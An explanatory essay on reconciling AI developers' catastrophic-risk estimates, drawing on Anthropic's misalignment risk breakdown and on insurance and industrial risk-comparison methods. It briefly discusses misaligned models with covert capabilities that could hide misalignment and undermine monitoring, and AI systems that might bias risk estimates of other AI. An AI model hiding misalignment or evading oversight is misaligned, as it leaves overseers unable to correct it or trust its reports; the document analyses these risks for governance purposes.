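Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks down the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings in enough detail to fill a column of a reconciliation table. The breakdown applies mainly to two AI models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the breakdown for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

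Anthropic estimates the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, minus the harm its safeguards prevent. Under the definition Zvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the constitution Anthropic wrote for the model. A harmful intention can therefore count even if it never shows in the output's wording.

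Anthropic divides this total into three parts:

- Covered pathways: misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and causes harm through one of eight described pathways. Two involve interference with safety research, two involve flaws passed on to future AI models, two involve a model operating without authorisation, and two involve harm inside other AI developers or major governments.
- Uncovered pathways: misalignment that arises in the same way but causes harm by some other route.
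- Deliberately engineered misalignment: misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose, for example by corrupting training data.

Within the covered part, Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, from unknown misalignment. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if the conditions that trigger it are narrow enough for tests to miss. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

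For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

Risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

Anthropic's main claims translate into these ratings.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, by definition | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | No rating in the main claims | Somewhat low |
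| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, jointly with harm | Low, jointly with probability | Low |

Anthropic is less confident about the context-dependent row than about the "very low" probability in the row above. A reader can partly make up for the missing harm rating by assuming the worst harm in scope and checking whether the other two factors keep the risk down. Zvi disputes the third factor because he thinks safeguards are unlikely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. If he is right, almost all the reassurance has to come from the "very low" probability.

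The other two parts of the total have no such factors. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low". For uncovered pathways, it claims its "threat modeling is sufficient", which comes close to assuming zero. Zvi objects that Anthropic chose the eight pathways and prepared for them, so its success with them is weak evidence about dangers it hasn't thought of. He says the pathways would be better evidence if they resembled a held-out test set, meaning problems Anthropic had not seen while designing its safeguards. He also points to the OpenAI failures that led to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the harm was incidental, including corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline, whereas the pathways mostly describe an AI model causing harm on purpose.

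Anthropic rates both the covered part and the total "low". Axios noted that the total was up from "very low", but even "low" might understate it. Anthropic doesn't define the boundary between "low" and "medium", but if "low" meant anything up to 1%, two parts at 0.7% each would total 1.4% and fall outside it.

### Regrouping within one company and between companies

Anthropic's earlier reports group the same subject differently from its August report. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes nine pathways in the pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The February 2026 report had eight, under the heading "Sabotage", and used a different set of claims from the August report to argue against them. The April report on Claude Mythos Preview had six pathways, and the August report had eight.

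The April report contains good examples of two of the marks, assumed zero and exclusion. Anthropic left out pathways that depend on use outside the company because only selected customers had access to the model, and it judged that this made the risk too small to consider. This is an assumed zero with a stated reason, which a reader can check, for instance by asking who the selected customers were. Honest mistakes by the model and intentional misuse by people are exclusions, because Anthropic put them outside the threat model without claiming they were small.

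The factors also differ between the two reports. In April, Anthropic assessed how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. The second factor corresponds roughly to the August report's factor for the share of harm not prevented. The first combines whether the model is misaligned with whether it acts on that misalignment, and the April report has no separate factor for the amount of harm. Matching the reports factor by factor would therefore involve some guesswork. Comparing the six pathways they share would work better, because both reports also assess pathways individually.

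Comparisons with other companies leave more gaps. The next table compares Anthropic's misalignment estimate with OpenAI's September 2026 classification of its Astra model and the estimates of harm from weapons misuse in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro. The table's marks apply only to these disclosures.

| Heading | Anthropic, misalignment | OpenAI, Astra's cybersecurity level | Google DeepMind, weapons misuse |
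|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model causes harm on its own initiative | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| People use a model for chemical or biological weapons | Excluded, but assessed in another section | Excluded | Included, together with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| People use a model for cyberattacks | Excluded | Ability included, likelihood excluded | Excluded |

No row has an amount of risk in more than one column, so the table doesn't support a ranking. Astra's "Critical" level measures capability, so it can't go into the table as an amount of risk. In a full estimate of misalignment at OpenAI, that capability would already be an input to the expected harm if the model were misaligned, so adding it as a separate component would count it twice.

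Weapons misuse is a more promising heading. Anthropic's August report has a separate section on chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's estimates also include radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare them, a reader would need Google DeepMind to split its estimates, or a separate estimate of the radiological and nuclear part to add to Anthropic's. Merging Anthropic's ratings for novel and non-novel weapons would match OpenAI's single biological and chemical category, but the reader would still be comparing a risk rating with a capability threshold.

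### A worked comparison with one missing component

Suppose two developers, C and D, each publish an estimate of the chance that their AI models cause a defined catastrophe within a year. C reports 1.0% and D reports 0.6%. The components, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Heading | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the deployed model | 0.4 | Not given separately |
| Misuse of stolen weights | 0.3 | Not given separately |
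| Both kinds of misuse | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Internal use of the model | 0.3 | Excluded |
| Published total | 1.0 | 0.6 |

D gives a single figure for misuse, so C's two misuse figures have to be combined before comparing them. On the components that both cover, C's estimate is 0.7 and D's is 0.6, a difference of only about a sixth, whereas C's published total is two-thirds higher than D's.

To compare the full totals, let x be D's missing risk from internal use. D's total is then 0.6 + x, which is greater than C's when

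0.6 + x > 1.0, or x > 0.4

The break-even value for the missing component is 0.4. C puts the risk from its own internal use at 0.3, so a reader who can't estimate x can ask the easier question of whether D's is likely to be more than a third higher. It could easily be if D gives AI agents wide access to its systems and monitors them less than C does, but it probably isn't if D hardly uses its models internally.

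Estimates are also hard to compare when a developer doesn't disclose which components its figure includes. Suppose D publishes 0.6 without stating whether that includes internal use. If it does, 0.6 is D's total, but its misuse component could be anything from 0 to 0.6 and can't be matched with C's 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.6 is the misuse component and the total is unknown. D could clarify whether its total or its misuse component can be compared by stating the scope in one sentence, without revealing any sensitive evidence.

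### Double counting and dependence

Adding components gives the right total only if each harm appears under just one heading. For example, an AI model working inside C might help outsiders steal the weights, which they then use in an attack. C could count that attack under stolen weights or under internal use. If C has counted 0.1 points of such attacks under both, its true total is 0.9 and the break-even value for D falls to 0.3.

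The choice of heading also affects the matched figures. The misuse comparison remains 0.7 against 0.6 if the shared 0.1 stays under stolen weights, but becomes 0.6 for both developers if it moves to internal use. A reconciliation table therefore needs a rule for choosing the heading, such as placing each attack under the first failure that made it possible.

Readers could make this mistake with Anthropic's August report, which divides the same risk in several ways. The report assesses the covered risk by kind of misalignment and again by pathway. It breaks down the claim that safeguards would probably prevent harm differently, separating internal from external use and reversible from irreversible threats. A reader has to pick one of these breakdowns, because adding the risk for context-dependent misalignment to the risk for a particular pathway would count their overlap twice.

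Overlap isn't always an error by the developer. Two different catastrophes can happen in the same year, and "at least one catastrophe" then counts that year once while the separate probabilities count it twice. For any set of components,

largest component ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of components

For C, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between 0.4% and 1.0%. The low end requires that the other two kinds of catastrophe happen only in years when the deployed model also causes one. If the three were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.996 × 0.997 × 0.997, or 0.997%, which is negligibly different from the sum. For small risks, only strong dependence makes addition misleading. If C had published expected deaths instead of probabilities, the components would add exactly, as long as it counted no death twice.

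Dependence matters more when factors multiply, as they do in Anthropic's breakdown. Consider an invented case with ten harmful attempts by an AI model. Nine would each cause 1 unit of harm, and safeguards prevent 90% of that. The tenth would cause 100 units, but it involves a more capable use of the model and safeguards prevent only 20%. The average harm per attempt is 10.9 and the average share not prevented is 17%, so multiplying the averages gives about 1.9 units per attempt. The correct figure is

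(9 × 1 × 0.10 + 1 × 100 × 0.80) / 10 = 8.09

Multiplying the averages understates the remaining harm more than fourfold. Anthropic's formula avoids this error if its last factor is the share of *harm* that gets through. But a test showing that monitors catch most *attempts* doesn't establish that share unless the attempts they miss are no worse than the ones they catch.

Arguments for a low rating can also depend on one another. In the August report, Anthropic supports its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: earlier AI models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. Each line alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

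How much Anthropic's four lines of evidence together lower the estimated probability depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines reduce the odds to 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.14%. If all four repeat the same information, they count only once, and the odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The combined effect of Anthropic's four lines is presumably between the two. They draw on different sources, but a model that could hide its misalignment would weaken more than one of them.

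Anthropic acknowledges a dependence of this kind in its report. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them undermine the oversight that the rest of the assessment relies on. According to Zvi, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Several cells in a reconciliation table could therefore be wrong at once. If three assumptions each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 cases, but if they all relied on one premise with a 5% chance of being wrong, they would fail together once in 20.

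### Putting a bound on what is undisclosed

An empty cell often becomes a zero because spreadsheets treat it as one when adding. For D, this would turn "internal use not assessed" into "internal use is safe", and reward D for leaving it out. Zero is only the lower bound for the missing component, since a probability can't be negative, and the upper bound has to be supported by an argument.

One source of a bound is a broader estimate that contains the missing component. If D also states that the chance of this catastrophe from all uses of its models is below 1.2%, and its misuse figure of 0.6% doesn't overlap with internal use, then internal use accounts for less than 0.6 percentage points. That limit is above the break-even value of 0.4, so a reader still can't rank C and D. If D's overall limit were 0.9%, internal use would account for less than 0.3 points, and D's total would be lower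 than C's. Even a loose bound is enough to rank the two developers if it rules out every value on one side of the break-even value.

Another developer's figure is a weaker guide. C's 0.3 for internal use is a starting point for estimating D's risk, but it is an upper bound only if there is reason to think that D uses its models no more widely than C does and protects them at least as well.

Later observations can sometimes limit the plausible values of a component. For example, The Next Web reported 133 million contractor exchanges without bioweapon filters, traffic that Anthropic's February assessment had in effect assumed to be zero. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a setting meant for internal use had switched off answer blocking and alert logging on platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated the models' responses. Many of the firms that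 recruited them had no screening that could stop even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the exchanges for high-risk biological content. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning malicious use, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

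The tightness of this bound depends on what share of malicious exchanges the classifier misses. Suppose it has an independent 50% chance of catching each one. The probability that it would miss all of five such exchanges is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five or more would be unlikely to go undetected. But the chances would not be independent if one person phrased requests in a way that the classifier didn't recognise, and that person could have sent hundreds.

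Even a perfect search would bound only the past misuse of this one gap. According to Clubic, Anthropic concluded that other, unknown problems of the same kind had become more likely, and it raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Developers can't search traffic for misuse of a gap that nobody has found, but a break-even value can still be calculated. If C's estimate of 1.0% took no account of unknown gaps and a regulator had set a limit of 1.5%, those gaps would have to add more than 0.5 percentage points, half of all the risk C had counted, before C exceeded the limit.

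## Running different models on the same inputs

A reconciliation table shows which components two estimates share, but not why their amounts for a shared component differ. One developer may have a more dangerous AI model, or may only use a more pessimistic method. Insurers can test for differences in method by running several catastrophe models on the same list of buildings. The list is an example of common test inputs, which are scenarios, exposures or data given to every modeller so that differences in results come from the models.

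Suppose modeller X expects insurer P to lose $60 million a year, and modeller Y expects insurer Q to lose $30 million. Nobody can tell from these two figures whether X's model gives higher estimates or P has riskier buildings. If Y then runs its model on P's buildings and gets $50 million, the two models differ by a factor of only 1.2 for those buildings. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is Y's estimate of the difference between the two insurers' buildings.

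Modellers can also run X and Y on the same storm, as well as the same buildings. The results then can't differ because of assumptions about how often storms strike, so any remaining gap must come from the estimates of the wind at each building or the damage it does.

### Florida's seven hurricane models

Florida requires tests like these before insurers can use a hurricane model to support their proposed rates. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, after the insolvencies that followed Hurricane Andrew. Heitfield (2026), in *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Board, describes what modellers have to submit. Besides written answers about every part of their method, they must provide three kinds of output:

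- the loss cost in each ZIP code for different types of home (wood-framed, masonry and mobile), with no deductible
- the losses from particular storm scenarios
- the loss cost for the whole state

Loss cost is the average annual loss per dollar of insured value, so the size of a portfolio doesn't affect it. Setting the deductible to zero removes differences in policy terms. The storm scenarios remove differences in storm frequency. If two models give the same loss for a particular storm, but one has a statewide loss cost 50% higher, the modellers probably disagree about how often storms strike. Comparing one storm isn't enough to be sure, because the models might match at that wind speed and differ at others.

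The commission makes much of this material public, which allowed Heitfield to compare the seven models that had its approval in 2019 and again in 2021. Heitfield averaged each model's loss costs for wood-framed and masonry homes, and measured disagreement in each ZIP code by the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the seven forecasts / mean of the seven forecasts

In 2021 the coefficient of variation averaged 0.311 across ZIP codes. For a $400,000 house with the average loss cost of 0.425%, the mean forecast would be $1,700 a year and the standard deviation about $530. The coefficient ranged from 0.153 where the models agreed most to 0.622 where they agreed least. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest forecasts were similar to the average forecasts for the next quarter down. The models also disagreed about how quickly risk changes between the north and south of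 the state, and about how much riskier the coast is than inland areas.

All seven modellers start from the same federal record of Atlantic storms, which goes back to the 1850s. Heitfield therefore attributes the spread mainly to the modellers' assumptions and judgement. For example, some modellers give less weight to old storms because they think those storms are less representative of today's climate. The coefficient of variation measures disagreement only in the final loss, so it can't show which assumptions matter most.

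Homeowners seem to pay more for insurance because of this disagreement. Heitfield combined the forecasts with premiums in 560 ZIP codes, home to 76% of the state's population, and controlled for the mean forecast, house prices, income and population density. Insurers charged more where the models disagreed more. If the coefficient had been 10% lower in 2021, the annual premium in the median ZIP code would have been an estimated $50 to $90 lower, or about 1.5% to 2.7%.

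The lower figure comes from comparing each ZIP code with itself in 2019 and 2021, a period in which some modellers made major updates. This removes the effect of lasting differences between places, such as exposure to other hazards. But the comparison covers only two years, and something else that affects premiums may have changed at the same time. Heitfield's data also can't show why disagreement between models would raise prices. Insurers may charge extra when they are unsure of the odds, or they may pick whichever approved model justifies the highest rate.

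### Flood models on shared and separate portfolios

The evidence on flood models is weaker because the modellers use only some of the same inputs. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares seven flood models by burn rate, the average annual loss per $1,000 of insurance cover.

KatRisk, Verisk and RMS all ran their models on the same portfolio, the policies that the US government's National Flood Insurance Program had in force on 31 May 2022, although RMS modelled only coastal flooding. For the whole portfolio, Verisk's burn rate of $2.75 was 19% above KatRisk's $2.31. In Florida, KatRisk's burn rate of $2.75 was 22% above Verisk's $2.26. Both gaps come from the models, because the policies were identical. Someone who saw only the national figures would have wrongly concluded that Verisk was more pessimistic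 than KatRisk about Florida.

A common portfolio also lets outsiders check the models against actual claims. Dusseau and colleagues adjusted the programme's claims since 1978 for inflation and growth in cover, which gave a historical burn rate of $1.74. The three models averaged $1.80, less than 4% higher. The models may be accurate, but this close match makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The average leaves out losses beyond the 150-year level, roughly the worst year in the record. This cap is reasonable, since 47 years of claims can't test an estimate of much rarer floods, but without it the models average $2.63, or 51% above the historical figure. The historical rate also depends on the years chosen, and rises to $2.37 if only claims since 2000 are used.

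Three other modellers had submitted flood models to the Florida commission, each using its own set of properties. The burn rate was $2.20 for Aon's model and $1.81 for a public model from Florida International University, but only $0.17 for Karen Clark & Company's. Dusseau and colleagues consider the comparison valid because all three modellers used the federal programme's policy data and the burn rate adjusts for the amount of cover.

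That adjustment removes differences in portfolio size but not in composition. Suppose two modellers agree that floods cost $10 a year per $1,000 of cover on a floodplain and $1 elsewhere. A portfolio with 60% of its cover on the floodplain has a burn rate of $6.40, and one with 10% there has a burn rate of $1.90. The rates differ more than threefold even though the modellers agree on the risk in both places. In Florida, a common source of policy data makes such a large difference in composition less likely, but a shared portfolio would have ruled it out.

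Dusseau and colleagues suggest that Karen Clark & Company's damage curves explain part of its low figure. In its model, a building in 15 feet of inland floodwater loses at most 56.8% of its value, compared with 73.7% in Aon's. Aon's damage figure is 30% higher at that depth, but its burn rate is about 13 times as high. The proportional gap in damage may be wider in shallow water. If it isn't, most of the difference in burn rates must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the modellers simulate floods. For storm surge, Karen Clark & Company generates peak water heights statistically and spreads the water over the land as if filling a bathtub, without simulating how it flows.

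Models with similar totals can also differ widely at the local level. Aon's model and the university's have burn rates for Florida within about 20% of each other, but across ZIP codes the variation in one accounts for less than half of the variation in the other (an R² of 0.47). The R² between Aon's model and Karen Clark & Company's is 0.10. In some ZIP codes, one model has a loss rate near zero and another has almost $100 per $1,000.

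### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Like AI developers, engineers who assess rare industrial accidents often have few past losses to check their work against. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant in a European project called ASSURANCE. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the teams were to work independently. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reported the results.

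The teams came from consultancies, universities, research institutes and Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They received the same plant documents, visited the site once and got the same answers to their questions. The organisers altered the plant's surroundings and weather to hide its identity, and assumed a denser population than actually lived nearby. Each team first looked for hazards in its own way, then assessed a common list of accidents. Six teams estimated frequencies. Selected results, in events per million years, show how far apart they were.

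| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 59 | 730 | 12 |
| One of ten pressurised tanks ruptures | 0.5 | 13 | 26 |
| A truck's tank ruptures catastrophically | 0.0015 | 0.23 | about 150 |
| The arm that unloads ships ruptures or disconnects | 4.1 | 5,800 | about 1,400 |
| The arm that unloads trucks ruptures or disconnects | 0.15 | 3,700 | about 25,000 |

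The teams received the same documents but still used different inputs. For a leak from the main feed pipe, they assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. For another pipe, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year and others assumed continuous use, which is more than 400 times as much. Two teams took their failure rate for the refrigerated tank from the same source, but one used a figure 50 times as high as the other's because they had classified the tank's outer containment differently.

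The estimates for the truck arm differ by more than the number of deliveries can explain, since every team assumed either 10 or 20 deliveries a year. The rest of the difference comes from how often the teams expected an arm to fail and which causes they counted. The highest estimate came mostly from causes other than mechanical failure and excess pressure, such as the arm moving too far.

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that when inputs differ, nobody can tell whether a difference in estimates comes from the inputs or from the models. The teams couldn't all adopt one set of inputs, because they had broken the accidents down into different events, and an input required by one model might not be used in another. The project therefore went on to narrower case studies, in which the teams shared as many engineering assumptions as possible.

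The teams agreed much better on rankings. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank last among the common accidents, and four put the failure of the ship arm first. Someone deciding which accident to prevent first could have used the results despite the enormous spread.

The seventh team's results were almost the reverse. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, rather than estimating frequencies. It ranked the truck tank accident among the most likely, because one or two failures would be enough, and the ship arm accident among the least likely, because it would take four. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers means little without judging how good they are. The same objection applies to an AI developer that lists many safeguards without estimating how often each one fails.

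The report also cites an earlier benchmark exercise on the reliability of engineered systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. If the same is true of AI developers, the range one of them publishes will understate how much informed people disagree.

### Swapping one factor at a time

If two estimates have the same structure, a reader can look for the source of their disagreement without organising a joint exercise. The reader starts with one estimate and replaces its factors, one at a time, with those from the other. In this invented example, developers E and F each estimate the yearly number of successful attacks carried out using their AI models.

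| Factor | E | F | F divided by E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds if safeguards fail | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The totals differ by a factor of 2.5, and so do the chances of success, so a reader might conclude that the developers disagree about nothing else. In fact E expects five times as many attempts, and F expects safeguards to fail five times as often. These two disagreements cancel. Replacing E's factors in the order of the table makes this visible:

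0.02 → 0.004 → 0.01 → 0.05

Giving both developers the same input would also have revealed it. If a regulator told them to assume ten attempts a year, E's estimate would stay at 0.02, but F's would rise to 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 12.5 times E's. Common inputs can move estimates further apart, as they do here, because the original ratio made the developers look far more alike than they are.

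When an estimate is a single product, a given swap multiplies it by the same ratio whatever the order. Replacing E's attempts with F's always divides the total by five, but the size of the drop depends on the order. The total falls by 0.016 (from 0.02 to 0.004) if attempts are the first factor to change, and by 0.20 (from 0.25 to 0.05) if they are the last.

Once an estimate adds pathways together, even the ratios depend on the order in which the factors are replaced. Suppose both developers add 0.01 attacks a year from stolen weights, a pathway that these three factors don't affect. E's total is now 0.03 and F's is 0.06. If the reader replaces E's safeguards factor first, the total rises 3.7-fold, from 0.03 to 0.11. If the reader replaces it last, the total rises threefold, from 0.02 to 0.06. The swap changes only one pathway, so its effect on the total depends on how large that pathway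 is at the time.

A reader can deal with this by averaging each factor's effect over all six orders, which gives the factor's Shapley value. The averages here are −0.092 for attempts, +0.046 for success and +0.076 for safeguards, which add up to the difference of 0.03. The extremes are also worth reporting, because the effect of attempts ranges from −0.016 to −0.20 depending on the order.

Swapping also assumes that both developers define each factor the same way. E might count everyone who asks an AI model for help with an attack, while F might count only groups with a laboratory and money. That would explain why F has fewer attempts and a higher chance of success. Combining E's ten attempts with F's 5% chance of success would then assume ten well-equipped groups a year, which neither developer expects. If the definitions don't match, it is safer to swap the number of attempts and the chance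 of success together. Their product is 0.2 for E and 0.1 for F, so that part of the estimate differs by only a factor of two.

### What AI developers could share

For AI, the equivalent of running two catastrophe models on one portfolio would be to apply each developer's method to both developers' AI systems. With invented numbers for developers G and H, the chance of a defined catastrophe within a year might be:

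| | G's AI system | H's AI system |
|---|---|---|
| G's method | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| H's method | 1.5% | 3.0% |

G would publish 0.5% and H would publish 3.0%, six times as much. The other two cells show that H's system is twice as risky as G's by either method, and that H's method gives a result three times as high as G's for either system.

Competitors are unlikely to give each other access to unreleased models, but they could all assess the same hypothetical one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that would suit this. It has six steps:

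1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
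5. Ask experts how an AI model with given abilities would change each value.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of total risk.

The fifth step already contains a common input. The experts consider an imaginary AI model that can reliably solve a benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty but mostly fails at harder ones. They might estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model would develop a particular kind of malware. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Repeating the question for about five levels of difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark performance to the chance of success.

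Each developer could draw its own such curve for the same imaginary models, and differences between the curves would then come from judgement about what the capabilities make possible. Alternatively, developers could all use one curve and enter their own benchmark results, so that differences between their risk estimates would come from the AI models and how the developers had tested them.

The method is furthest along in cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a companion set of cyber models. These take their attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and use two cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators. AI raised the estimated risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons. In some scenarios attackers gained new abilities, and in others they could make more attempts or needed less skill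 to start. Two developers, such as E and F, could therefore agree on how much AI increases risk but disagree about why.

There is little evidence that the estimates are right. To test one expert reviewer, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and an expert may notice a planted error without knowing the correct value.

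The benchmarks also need to be hard enough to tell AI models apart, and Anthropic says its most concrete ones no longer are. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent of cybersecurity's MITRE ATT&CK, so developers would first have to agree on the attack steps in those areas.

Some AI risk models don't have factors that a reader can swap. In a Bayesian network, for example, the probability of each event depends on the state of others, so there might be no single figure for "the chance that safeguards fail", because the chance varies with the attacker's skill. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing the outputs of models with such different structures is a problem in itself. The teams at the ammonia plant had the same difficulty, and developers could respond as that project did, by agreeing on narrow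 scenarios and comparing the results for each. Developers whose totals differ widely might still rank safeguards in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues think that such agreement can matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

### The Treasury's terrorism questionnaire

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose an exercise for AI similar to one the US Treasury runs for insurers. Every year, the Treasury sends insurers a questionnaire about an invented terrorist attack, as part of a programme under which the government shares extreme losses. In this year's scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and release malware against a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours.

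All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those eligible respond. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. The high response rate shows that a government can get hundreds of competing companies to work through the same scenario, though it doesn't mean their answers are accurate.

The questionnaire has two gaps as a way to compare models. First, each insurer answers for its own policies, so if one expects to lose $200 million and another $50 million, the first may just insure more buildings near the crash. This suits the Treasury, which wants to know the industry's losses. Second, the Treasury receives the results in anonymous, aggregated form. A comparison of AI developers would need to use the same AI system, safeguards and attack for every developer, and to name the companies.

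The second gap concerns frequency. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write the total loss up to time t as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The Treasury's questions are about Z. An example from 2024 that Carpenter and colleagues quote describes a car bomb in Atlanta with 15,000 curies of caesium-137, down to the wind speed, and asks for the resulting losses. It doesn't ask how likely the bomb is. A questionnaire of that kind would miss the whole disagreement between E and F, which is about how often attacks succeed.

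*Dark Speculation* therefore goes further than the Treasury, proposing that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate both the losses and the probabilities. The two groups would stay independent and repeat the exercise regularly. Independence should help because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable is probably a poor judge of its likelihood. If the same underwriters assessed every developer, they would use the same method for each, so a difference between their estimates for two companies would reflect the companies' models and safeguards, or at least what the underwriters had learned about them.

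Underwriters are likely to estimate losses better than probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue in their proposal for AI that a biological attack or a massive cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already have to consider when AI isn't involved. That argument doesn't extend to the chance that an AI model's safeguards fail, which few insurers have had reason to study. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and trigger others, unlike the bounded attacks in the Treasury's scenarios. A first exercise could cover only a cyberattack on one industry, with separate estimates of the loss, the chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts.

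### Tuning to the test and shared mistakes

Developers would have an incentive to tune their methods to a known test. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts were already worried about companies gaming benchmarks. In Heitfield's theoretical analysis of insurance, if a regulator caps premiums according to whichever approved risk model an insurer submits, and the cap is low enough to constrain prices, every insurer gains by submitting the most pessimistic model, whatever it believes about the risk. AI developers would usually have the opposite incentive, because a low risk estimate makes it easier to justify releasing a product.

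A regulator could make tuning harder by requiring developers to submit their complete method before they see the scenarios and to use the same version for their published estimate. A developer that made its method more optimistic for the test would at least have to publish an estimate based on the same optimism, which outsiders could challenge. New scenarios each year would also help, as they do in the Treasury's exercise.

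The regulator would also find other problems by asking follow-up questions. If E estimated 0.02 attacks for ten attempts a year, the regulator could ask about twenty attempts. E's method should then give 0.04. An answer of 0.025 might be defensible if the additional groups were less skilled, but E would have to say so and give a lower chance of success for them.

A developer could also tune the AI system itself. If a scenario involved a particular toxin, the developer could add a filter for that toxin and then truthfully report a low risk. The estimate would be accurate for that scenario but misleading about similar ones. To detect this, the regulator would need to keep some scenarios secret and have them involve other toxins of comparable danger.

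Errors in shared inputs are harder to protect against. All seven Florida models use the same storm record, so if it misses hurricanes from the nineteenth century, every forecast could be too low while the coefficient of variation stayed small. In the example with ten attempts a year, E's answer was 0.02 and F's was 0.25. If the true number of attempts were 40, the answers should have been 0.08 and 1.0. Both estimates would be too low by a factor of four, but the ratio between them would still be 12.5.

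Murray and colleagues experiment with using language models in place of scarce human experts. If several developers did the same, their estimates might agree because the language models had learned from much the same text and shared the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the systems making the estimates would be of the same kind as the systems being assessed, and might eventually have reasons to bias the results.

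Running each scenario with several values for the uncertain inputs, such as 2, 10 and 40 attempts a year, would show whether a conclusion depends on them. Developers should also publish a second estimate that uses their own best inputs. A company that thinks ten attempts is far too low could then use a higher number, and readers would see how much that raises its estimate.

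## Dividing a shared risk between developers

For harms that each company causes separately, a regulator can estimate the risk from the whole AI industry by adding up the developers' estimates. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of an AI model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the chance of an escape, and five independent ones would bring it to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

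Adding developers' risk estimates together gives the wrong total when an attacker needs only one AI model and could get it from any of several developers. It also gives the wrong total when one company's model causes harm inside another company, because both companies may count the same harm.

### Five equivalent models

Suppose the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% if no capable AI model exists and 1.5% if at least one does, and that five developers each offer an equivalent model. The percentages match the medians from an expert survey described below, but the five developers are hypothetical.

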